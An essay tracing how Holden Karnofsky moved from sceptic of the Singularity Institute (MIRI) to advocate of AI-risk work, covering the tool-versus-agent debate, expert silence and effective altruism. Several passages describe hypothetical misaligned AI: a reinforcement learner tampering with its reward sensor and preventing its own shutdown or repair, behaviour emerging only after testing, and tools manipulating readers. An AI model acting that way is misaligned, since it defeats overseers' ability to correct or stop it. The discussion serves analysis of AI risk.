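# Holden Karnofsky's "Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About" (2016)

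## What Karnofsky believed before: GiveWell and the 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) is a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He wrote that he had become much more favourable towards work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, towards the effective altruism community (people who use evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible), and towards projects whose results can't be checked quickly. Open Philanthropy relies heavily on its leaders' personal judgement in choosing what to fund, and Karnofsky said his shift from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in its decision to take up AI risk.

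Karnofsky himself had made the sceptic's case at length in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

In 2006, while working at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld looked for data on what charities achieve and found that much of it did not exist. The next year they founded GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities and publishes its reasoning for donors. GiveWell looked for programmes that were proven, cost-effective and able to grow. These criteria led it mostly to health charities in poor countries and ruled out any charity concerned with a technology that did not yet exist.

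In *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (September 2011), Karnofsky complained that GiveWell had constrained its research by fixing its areas of focus in advance. GiveWell Labs, a new arm of the organization, would consider any giving opportunity in any sector, and GiveWell expected to spend a quarter of its research time on this work. GiveWell Labs grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which directs the giving of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

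The Singularity Institute was tiny for its ambitions. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff that February, it was spending about $500,000 a year on four full-time employees and a handful of fellows who received room and board. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Its staff wanted to make sure that someone built a "Friendly" artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone built an unfriendly one. They used "AGI" to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, used the term "Friendly" for a system whose objectives match what humans value. The problem of giving a very capable system such objectives is now called the value alignment problem.

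### Deference to absent experts

Karnofsky first encountered these ideas in 2007, the year he started GiveWell, through people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman in the circle around the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, the long document behind the 2016 post, he writes that he found the topic fascinating and accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, that it might transform society, and that nothing guaranteed its objectives would be good.

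He held back because he felt unqualified to judge. He thought the most important fact about the institute was that hardly anyone with seemingly relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that an idea with so little acceptance deserved its reputation, and that the right experts would have a strong rebuttal if he found them. The staff's view of their own abilities made him even more suspicious, because they seemed to think there was a real possibility that they would build AGI themselves, well before anyone else.

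Karnofsky still took the danger of AI seriously. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell post from June announcing that he would attend the institute's annual conference, he already believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. In the February 2011 interview, he granted that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, but added that his intuitions about the institute's work "don't matter much" because he knew so little about AI research. He looked instead to people who should know more. The famous ones ignored the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed with the arguments for reasons similar to his own.

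That is an inference from silence. Experts may be silent because they have a crushing objection and can't be bothered to state it, or because they have never considered the question, and an outsider can't tell which. Karnofsky later decided that the second explanation was closer to the truth, but in 2011 he was still trying to guess what the objection might be.

In the February interview, the staff had named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a supporter. They said he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and found none. Karnofsky answered that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. The two spoke in May 2011 and argued by email until late June. Over the same period, Karnofsky tried out an idea of his own on the institute's supporters, none of whom had a good answer to it. He also tried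 it on friends in technical fields outside that circle, who often found it intuitive. He began to think this was the argument the experts had been keeping to themselves.

### The first objection: a checked design would still fail

Karnofsky (2012) published his full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on Less Wrong, the discussion site where most of the institute's supporters gathered. He began by restating their argument. An AGI may arrive within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, which it will act to maximise. It will be too powerful for anyone to stop. Human values are a tiny subset of possible values, so the result will be catastrophic unless its makers design the utility function very carefully. So somebody must work out a theory of Friendliness first.

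Karnofsky replied by supposing that the institute had built its AGI, developed a formal argument that the AGI's utility function was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. If the institute then switched the AGI on, he put the probability of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI's at over 90%.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He borrowed a comparison from Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter, who pointed out that cryptographers have decades of practice and still discover that their security proofs are wrong or that their formal definition of security left something out. Karnofsky thought this understated the difficulty. The programmers might formalise their values correctly and find that the values themselves lead to disaster. Or the utility function might be fine but the machine's model of the world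 flawed, in a way that shows only after the machine has made large changes to its surroundings. His argument rested on a general conviction that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Yudkowsky answered that a proof was meant to keep a system's goals stable while the system rewrote itself, not to guarantee safety by itself. Most of the work, he said, lay in choosing the right thing to prove. He asked how anyone could be so sure in advance if Karnofsky's 90% already allowed for that work, and argued that human values are complicated, but only finitely so. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, saw the objection as partly in the institute's favor, since his colleagues had been saying for years that the problem was very hard. He argued that it counted against them only if a safer route existed.

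### The second objection: tools and agents

Karnofsky distinguished between tools and agents. Both calculate the best action, but a tool shows the result to the user, while an agent acts on it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which is far better than he was at planning routes. It considers possible routes, scores each by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. The user can ask for another or ignore the answer. The software does not drive the car, and tricking the user into taking a particular road would serve no purpose.

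| | Tool AI | Agent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out which action A scores highest on parameter P, given data set D | Work out which action A scores highest on parameter P, given data set D |
| Step 2 | Report the result to the user: action A, its likely intermediate outcomes, other actions that score well | Carry out action A |

Karnofsky believed that nearly all modern software let programmers separate the first step from the second and choose which second step to write, so an AGI would most likely start out as a tool. He distinguished a tool, which has no wants to contain, from the "Oracle AI" that the institute's writers sometimes discussed and pictured as an agent locked in a box and made to answer questions. A tool might also make existing work on Friendliness obsolete, since people could ask it about the problem and safely experiment with any utility function they were considering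 for an agent. He argued that by writing as though AGI had to be an agent, the institute was steering people towards the more dangerous design.

He had first worked this out in emails with Tallinn about a "Google Maps AGI" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky supplied a few lines of mock code that would turn the user's request into a scoring function, predict the outcome of each possible action, and report the action with the best score. Tallinn replied that the danger was in the prediction step, which had to be as capable as any AGI and might have side effects of its own. A short "master" program could also turn the tool into an agent by querying the predictor and carrying out whatever it recommended, and competing groups would be under pressure to do this.

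Karnofsky agreed that the AGI would be enormously dangerous, but he worried about its owner. A greedy or malicious person could use it to take over the world and would have no interest in Friendliness research. He repeated the point in 2012, arguing that anyone reckless enough to launch an untested agent for power would not slow down to apply somebody's safety theory, so the remedy was security against such people. Tallinn considered the scenario in which the first AGI is a tool, has no side effects and never helps to create an agent. He gave it a probability of less than 10% just because it had so many conditions, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

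Yudkowsky replied to the published version in June 2012. He argued that the tool sounds simple because it is described in English, and that anyone who tried to write the program would run into several unsolved problems.

Choosing a plan is hard because no program could check every possible plan for curing a disease, just as Google Maps does not check every route. The program has to use shortcuts to search, and the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. Yudkowsky noted that it took 30 years of mathematics and programming to prove that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in at most 20 moves. Unlike Google Maps, a planner that could find such results unaided would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Predicting a plan's outcome is just as hard, because it requires a model of every relevant part of the world, including the user and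 what the user wants.

The program also has to explain its recommendations. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its owner asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a program names a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check by eye that the protein will fold as predicted. One could instruct the program to prefer plans that people understand, or reports that turn out to be accurate, but then it is choosing its words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from another commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

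He also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with. This seems his most damaging point, because Karnofsky expected AGI to arrive as a tool based on how software already worked. The hidden difficulties are a weaker objection. They show that a tool would need careful design by the sort of specialist the institute hoped to train, but Karnofsky had claimed only that tools were safer than agents. A planner that waits for a human to act at least gives the human a chance to refuse.

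Karnofsky defended his position in the comments, writing that programmers had often built interfaces that let people understand a program that did not think as they did. He gave Google Maps as an example. Yudkowsky replied with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he argued that it would be much harder to work out why it gave the answers it did. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good interfaces for seeing why. They did not resolve the disagreement, though the rise of deep learning later made Karnofsky doubt that such transparency was generally achievable.

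### The third objection: a scenario with too many conditions

Even if the institute was right about agents, its work would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before lesser systems had changed the world. Karnofsky thought such a jump unlikely. Specialised programs were overtaking people in one field after another, and long before AGI they might transform the study of AGI itself. He had told Tallinn on a call that the institute's work was like designing Facebook before the Internet, or even the computer, existed. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had joined that call and was if anything more doubtful. He thought the most likely possibility was that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would not apply to what happened.

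Karnofsky also suggested that Friendliness might come along with intelligence. As far as he could tell, the makers of Siri could measure its intelligence only by how helpful it was to people. He thought there was a greater than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

The first 90% figure assumes that the institute builds its machine and turns it on, while this one concerns whether its theory will affect the future at all. Together they express his view that the work would most likely do nothing, and that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would increase it. More common doubts, such as whether AGI was close or would attack anyone, troubled him much less. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only objections.

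Muehlhauser answered that Karnofsky had misunderstood the institute's mission. The institute wanted experts who could tell which research would stay relevant as AI developed, and it would need them even without a sudden jump. Karnofsky accepted that a broader mission weakened his objection, but said it also gave donors less to measure, so they would need more reason to trust the institute's people.

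### The organisation, and the argument from a tiny chance

Karnofsky did not trust them much. He had seen no public statement endorsing the institute's specific views from Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the supporters people usually cited to him. In 2011 he had urged the staff to test themselves by producing something outsiders could recognise as impressive, perhaps a speech recognition or translation program. They answered that publishing general knowledge about building AGI might bring the danger closer. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the year's budget was $541,080, also bothered him.

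His sharpest criticism concerned rationality. The institute's supporters believed they reasoned better than most people, and pointed to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of them, and disagreed with little. But he wanted to see achievements, because he thought enjoyable essays about rationality did not show that their author was rational, just as enjoyable essays about basketball would not show that their author could play.

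Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He had read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top of the post. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in the institute's own writing. Below the post, he listed what had changed since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan and several people watching the bank accounts. When someone suggested that lack of money had delayed these changes, he disagreed and blamed "a gap in general rationality".

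Many supporters fell back on telling Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success made the institute the best charity. He called this Pascal's Mugging, a term Yudkowsky had coined for arguments that treat a tiny chance of an enormous payoff as reason enough to act. He objected when the argument rested entirely on the size of the payoff and he had no sense of the probability beyond its seeming very low. But in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, he said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he were confident of the figures.

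Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied there that a person can be unsure of a probability and still be sure that it exceeds one in a million, which may be enough. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any threshold. In practice, this means treating the chance as zero, which is a strong position given that he said his knowledge of the subject came from two blogs and conversations with the institute's president.

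The institute's staff also rejected the tiny-chance argument, holding that the probabilities were not tiny. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. Karnofsky later admitted that for some time he had thought Pascal's Mugging was his main disagreement with most of the supporters, although the institute had consistently opposed such arguments.

### What would have changed his mind

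The 2012 post closes with a section headed "How I might change my views". Karnofsky warned that comments were unlikely to change his mind because there would be more of them than he could read. He promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board endorsed them as its official response and cleared them for publication. After that he might read more, or stop if the quality was poor. He said he might also change his views for other reasons, particularly if the institute had more impressive achievements or endorsements. If new arguments persuaded him that it was an outstanding place to give, he would probably try to raise money for it.

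Every item on that list concerned the institute. Endorsements mattered so much to him because he still believed that some community of computer scientists had a strong case against it, and he didn't say what evidence would convince him otherwise.

In July, Muehlhauser (2012) took up the offer in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He designated three texts as official, totaling 13,940 words: his own reply, his comment on the reforms, and Yudkowsky's post about tools. Karnofsky thanked them both but did not change his position. The achievements Muehlhauser had put forward were the Sequences, a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky was writing to teach rationality, and the annual conference. Karnofsky wrote that he had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient.

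## Why he changed his mind about AI risk, 2012 to 2016

Karnofsky changed his mind over the three years after 2012, though not because of that year's official replies. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he traces the change mainly to the question of why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments about the value alignment problem.

### Two explanations for the silence

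In 2012 Karnofsky believed that the more important a topic was, the more likely it was to have a community of credentialed experts. If AI risk mattered as much as MIRI claimed, there ought to be experts on it, and MIRI's staff did not seem to be among them. He therefore assumed that the real experts were silent because they had strong counterarguments, not because they had never engaged with the subject.

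To tell these two explanations apart, Karnofsky needed to see how experts responded when someone presented the arguments to them. Researchers with a strong counterargument should recognise the arguments and be able to answer them, while those who had never engaged with the arguments would find them new or improvise a reply.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or avoided them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. This was his first relevant evidence about the researchers' reasons, though it was second-hand.

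### Three interviews and a guess

GiveWell opened an investigation of AI risk in January 2014. By the end of April, Alexander Berger, one of its research analysts, had interviewed three computer science professors.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He was more worried about computer viruses because criminals have a reason to improve them, while researchers have little reason to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine such a threat arising by accident in the very long run, and thought the question deserved at least a little attention.

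Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he pointed out that learning systems run out of memory, as when a digital assistant he had worked on filled its disks in about a week. But he doubted that AI researchers were the right people to judge safety. He said the developers of jet propulsion may not have been well placed to predict whether people would use it to break the land speed record or build bombers.

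Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, already wanted the risks of AI addressed. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he explained why his colleagues ignored these risks. They associated the subject with science fiction and a fringe that usually lacked technical credentials. Some saw talk of danger as a technophobic attack on their field. They were also busy with more immediate problems, and nobody had a technical framework for studying the risks.

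None of the three gave the decisive objection that Karnofsky had once expected. But Mitchell's answer doesn't quite fit either of Karnofsky's explanations, because a researcher who thinks the danger is decades away has a reason to ignore it even without a rebuttal to the arguments. Russell mentioned that a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, had concluded much the same a few years earlier.

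GiveWell's staff disagreed about how to interpret this. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), Berger ranked AI behind biosecurity and geoengineering. He wrote that he was generally inclined to defer to the weight of expert opinion, but that no credible AI researchers had published a rigorous assessment to support their lack of concern. He suggested funding one, even if it found that they were right. Karnofsky added a note saying that he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He asked whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from neglect of something that might help, and guessed that it was neglect.

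### The reception of *Superintelligence*

That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that AI might go quickly from human-level ability to far beyond it, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent with the wrong objectives. In one of his examples, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips.

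Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, but stated more clearly and carefully. He writes in the long document that he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it received much favourable attention, Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and Karnofsky's friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The critics he read did not persuade him. His best guess had been that the experts were thinking of the distinction between tools and agents, but he did not see any AI researcher argue from it.

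Praise from public figures is weak evidence of what computer scientists think. The friends' reports are much better evidence, because people who have never heard an argument can't be withholding a rebuttal to it. The absence of the tool argument is also evidence, although something close to it came up in the 2014 interviews. Russell told GiveWell that a machine that only judged whether propositions were true would be less risky than an agent, since most of its dangers would depend on people's willingness to act on its judgments. He did not treat this as a reason to stop worrying.

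The critics' views are harder to weigh. Many of the critics had contributed to "The Myth of AI", an Edge.org discussion. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of its investigation, called their arguments broadly representative of the case against concern and largely unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many critics had attacked the wrong scenario, such as a conscious machine with negative emotions, when the serious worry was a machine that faithfully pursued a badly specified goal. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that some contributors probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom. If so, the discussion is good evidence that experts had not engaged with the case for concern, but it gives little indication of what they would say if they did. Karnofsky was also now relying on his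 own assessment of the arguments, which he had thought worth little in 2011.

Russell's agreement was not really a response to the book either, since he had told GiveWell much the same in February. A commenter on the Less Wrong thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* pointed out that his 2009 textbook already mentioned Yudkowsky by name, so a leading AI researcher had noticed these ideas in print three years before Karnofsky complained that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements. Russell's standard of proof was also lower than Karnofsky's. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he wrote on Edge that a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster was enough. That comes close to the reasoning Karnofsky had rejected as Pascal's Mugging.

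### The Puerto Rico conference

GiveWell paused its investigation when it learned of a conference on the subject organised by the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), the event brought AI builders from universities and companies to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015 to meet specialists in economics, law and ethics. It admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

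Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for more work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk committed $10 million to fund it. In its next progress report, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Karnofsky recognised that the letter was too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but the letter and the reports from the conference together convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments "had been falsified".

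"Falsified" is too strong. No powerful objection came up among people willing to spend four days on the subject, but researchers who thought it silly may well not have attended.

Open Philanthropy also read the letter as a reason for concern whatever the signatories had meant. If they wanted research on losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without saying so, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the risk weren't examining it. This reasoning works only if some other outcome would have counted against the risk. Researchers could have provided such evidence by refusing to sign and explaining why the worry was misplaced. The lack of open dissent is therefore the useful evidence, and the signatures add less than they seem to.

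### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the experts have strong counterarguments rather than having never engaged with the issue. Updating these odds means multiplying each side by the probability of the new observation under that explanation. The experts' silence is about equally likely under both explanations, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

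Then a book comes out, and the reception it gets is five times more likely if the experts had not engaged than if they had. This lowers the odds of strong counterarguments from 3:1 to 3:5, which means the probability falls from 75% to 37.5%.

A favourable report then arrives from a conference. If it is independent of the first and equally strong evidence, the odds fall to 3 to 25. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the second report repeats the first because the same people are behind both, and that an independent report would be favourable 50% of the time under "no engagement" and 10% of the time under "strong counterarguments". After a favourable first report, the chance of a second favourable report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% under "no engagement" and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% under "strong counterarguments". The second report is only about 1.4 times as likely under "no engagement" as under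 "strong counterarguments", so it barely shifts the odds.

| Evidence so far | Odds, strong counterarguments to no engagement | Probability of strong counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Silence only | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The book's reception | 3 to 5 | 37.5% |
| A second, independent report | 3 to 25 | about 11% |
| A second report from the same circle | 3 to 6.8 | about 31% |

The circles of people behind Bostrom's book and the conference overlapped. Bostrom's centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), listed organising the conference and writing its technical agenda among its activities. The Less Wrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* noted that the guests included famous people and many whom the site's readers would recognise. Steinhardt, who reported back to Karnofsky, was a friend he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. The signatures of researchers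 outside this circle were more independent evidence, but Karnofsky thought the letter they signed was too vague to prove much. He had also begun to favour "no engagement" by June 2014, so he already thought it more likely than not when the book appeared.

### Deep learning and a nearer date

Karnofsky had meanwhile been learning about the technology. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning trains a system to find whatever behaviour earns the most reward. He writes in the long document that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that both methods seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its answers. In 2012 he had considered these outcomes possible but unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools, and Open Philanthropy still thought it plausible that tools would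 come before agents.

Reinforcement learning also gave him a concrete example of how a goal can go wrong. DeepMind's Atari program learned to play video games by maximising its score. A far more capable system acting in the real world might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that measures the reward, and then preventing anyone from shutting the system down or repairing it. That would be a correct solution to the problem its designers had set. This behaviour might appear only after the system had passed its tests, once it had enough ability and access to carry it out.

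MIRI had improved too, particularly in its focus, which Karnofsky lists among the lesser reasons he changed his mind. He was still unsure whether the cause needed Open Philanthropy's money, since whatever had persuaded him might have persuaded other donors. But more than 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million from the programme Musk had backed with $10 million, and Open Philanthropy helped fund it. During 2015 Karnofsky also came to expect powerful AI much sooner.

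In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (6 May 2016), Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of developing it within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would not put it below 1%. In the survey he found most useful, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of broadly human-level AI by 2024, but he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt, who were working through the main unsolved problems in AI and had found none that clearly required decades of trial and error. All three were close friends, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

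He denied that this was Pascal's Mugging, because he had investigated the question and 10% was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller probabilities. For instance, he saw at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

A second post that month, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, made AI risk a major priority for 2016. Open Philanthropy planned to give it more senior staff time than any other cause, though not necessarily more money. Karnofsky and his colleagues had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they didn't know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question.

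These conversations were the most direct test of his two explanations, and they favour the "no engagement" explanation. But a few prominent researchers he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and their views would have mattered most. He admitted he might be in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists.

### A subject without experts

Karnofsky now attributed the silence to the lack of any field, academic or otherwise, that was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. In the September post, he wrote that the subject combined technical and social questions, had no direct bearing on any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong naturally to any branch of computer science. He thought nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the subject more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at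 MIRI.

Dietterich's remark about jet propulsion supports this, especially because he doubted one of the main premises of the case for concern. But a lack of experts cannot show that AI is dangerous, since plenty of bad ideas have no academic field either. In 2012 Karnofsky had counted the experts' silence against MIRI's arguments. When he decided that it meant little, he lost a reason to reject those arguments but had no new reason to believe them.

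The absence of experts on AI risk matters especially to a grantmaker. If hardly anyone has studied a possible catastrophe, money for studying it may go a long way, even if the danger turns out to be small. Karnofsky had to decide what to fund, so the absence of experts was a point in favour of funding work on AI risk.

His conclusion also makes the case for concern harder to test. If computer scientists are not experts on AI risk, their doubts count for less, and the people who have thought about the risk longest are mostly those who found it important to begin with. Karnofsky worried that respondents to surveys about when AI would arrive might be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, and the same caution applies to Bostrom and MIRI.

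### What he retracted

In 2012 Karnofsky said that official replies from MIRI, or more impressive achievements and endorsements, might change his views. Endorsements did help change them, but Russell and the signatories of the open letter were endorsing the importance of the problem, not MIRI. The official replies play almost no part in his 2016 account. His main reason, which he had not listed in 2012, was that the experts apparently had no unstated case for dismissing the risk.

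In the 2012 post he also called reducing global catastrophic risks a fairly promising cause, which GiveWell Labs planned to investigate. He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for organisations that might appear later. His opinion of the cause therefore changed less than the words "sceptic" and "advocate" suggest.

In the long document, Karnofsky revises only the second of his three objections, about tools and agents. He does not revisit the first, that even a carefully checked design would probably end in disaster. He could keep that objection and still worry about AI, since it implies that alignment is very hard. It was mainly a reason not to rely entirely on an untested theory, and much of the research he favoured in 2016, such as making machine learning easier to understand and more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, could begin with existing systems.

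His silence about the third objection is more surprising. He could hardly call the value alignment problem a real risk and still be over 90% sure that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would not matter, but he never said in the long document what replaced that figure. Karnofsky partly explained the change in the second May post. He wrote that he used to put significant weight on the argument that AI would change too much for present technical work to matter, but now gave it less weight because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and because his conversations had turned up problems worth working on whenever it came. He did not settle whether narrower AI would transform the world first, and Open Philanthropy still listed that among its uncertainties.

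## The other two changes: the effective altruism community and ideas without feedback loops

Karnofsky's early doubts about MIRI extended to the people who had introduced him to it, a circle of bloggers and their readers. In the 2016 post, he mostly uses "effective altruism community" to mean this circle, not the donors who came to him through GiveWell. In the long document he calls its members "pre-effective-altruists", because the term "effective altruism" did not exist when he met them in 2007 and altruism did not seem to him to be their main concern.

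Karnofsky enjoyed the company of effective altruists, who wrote at length about why they believed things, tried to reason by explicit rules of probability, and preferred intense argument to politeness. They also pointed him to "Astronomical Waste", a roughly five-page essay by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that the future could hold so many lives that utilitarians can simplify their goal to one maxim, "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently cut off most of its potential.

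Karnofsky doubted that he should act on any of this. The group had few accomplishments he could point to, and some of its members struck him as hard to work with and worse than most people at running organisations. The group's arguments reached very strange conclusions in a few steps of logic, and he saw little sign that anyone had investigated the facts in depth. His friends generally thought such arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He thought the group was far more willing than he was to accept extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence.

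Karnofsky's contacts thought he was only rejecting ideas because they sounded absurd. He conceded that this might have been a factor, even a major one, but he had known about the risk and watched for it. His conscious objection was that the group combined strange conclusions with thin arguments and little practical experience, which suggested that its members lacked the habits that catch subtle mistakes. He also suspected that he overrated arguments made in a style he liked, and he tried to become more like people who had achieved something.

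"Astronomical Waste" partly supports Karnofsky's view. In a January 2014 conversation with Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Karnofsky complained that the essay leaves out the question of whether other people are already working on the problem. If they are, another dollar may do more good elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that the conclusion could not follow without that step.

### What changed his view of the community

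AI risk was one of the biggest reasons Karnofsky changed his mind about the effective altruism community. He had seen AI risk as the community's strange obsession and now saw it as an early insight. Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy also compared possible causes by importance, neglectedness and how much progress seemed feasible. Most of the causes that excited effective altruists did well on these criteria, including farm animal welfare and preparation for pandemics and biological attacks. He concluded that the community's excitement about a cause was a better predictor than he had thought of whether he would find it promising.

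Karnofsky does not say how often other causes did equally well, so it is hard to tell how informative the effective altruism community's excitement was. He and many of his staff also belonged to the community, so their judgments weren't independent of it. People with the same goals and habits of reasoning will tend to choose the same causes. The community is therefore useful for predicting Open Philanthropy's choices, but its agreement is weaker evidence that they are good.

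He also got to know more of the people, and learned that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford did not rely on Pascal's Mugging and expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. Karnofsky had partly judged MIRI's leaders by its supporters, who had given him the opposite impression. Carl Shulman particularly impressed him by reading research as critically as GiveWell did.

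Several of the community's organisations, including MIRI, had lasted longer and seemed better run than Karnofsky would have predicted. Their work brought donors and strong job candidates to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. He called this a moderate update because it was too early to judge the long-run effects of most of their work.

Karnofsky had expected further study to bring him closer to conventional wisdom, but it brought him closer to the effective altruists. He decided that successful people were often too busy to think about these subjects, or had habits of thought suited to other work, and he gave up trying to imitate them. He now saw the effective altruism community as Open Philanthropy's closest "peer group". Nick Beckstead, who had joined the staff from Oxford, led new work on grants to help the community grow. Karnofsky still objected to many of the community's ideas and to some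 of its people and organisations.

### Feedback loops and selective processes

His early view of the community rested on a more general belief about where good ideas come from. In 2007 he thought that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that people did better through feedback loops, in which they try something, see how it goes, make small adjustments and try again many times. A restaurant does this when it changes its menu according to what sells. He thought good ideas also came from a selective process across society, in which many people try different things and others copy the visible successes, as when the bad restaurants in a town close and the good ones are imitated.

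Karnofsky thought that even enormous successes came about in these ways. He therefore saw little use in estimating how much good a project might do, and preferred to ask who was running it and how many chances they would have to discover something they hadn't anticipated. He thought most charities did badly by this standard, because what kept them going had little to do with whether they helped anyone. He hoped that GiveWell's measurements and openness would correct this. Work on AI risk looked especially bad to him, because nobody can adjust a plan through repeated attempts when the catastrophe may happen only once.

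He still held much of this view in January 2014, when he told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that "visualizing where it's all going" had a really bad record and simply doing good things had a really good one. By 2016 he saw a reasonable hope of doing a lot of good without feedback loops or selection, particularly through logical, empirical and scientific reasoning.

### The evidence from history

Some of his evidence came from a book of 100 notable foundation projects since 1900, which he reviewed for GiveWell in *Philanthropy's success stories* (2012). He was impressed by the role foundations played in the Green Revolution, which raised harvests in poor countries, and in the first combination drug therapy for AIDS. He writes in the long document that many successes stayed close to the funder's original plan and involved less trial and error than he would have expected.

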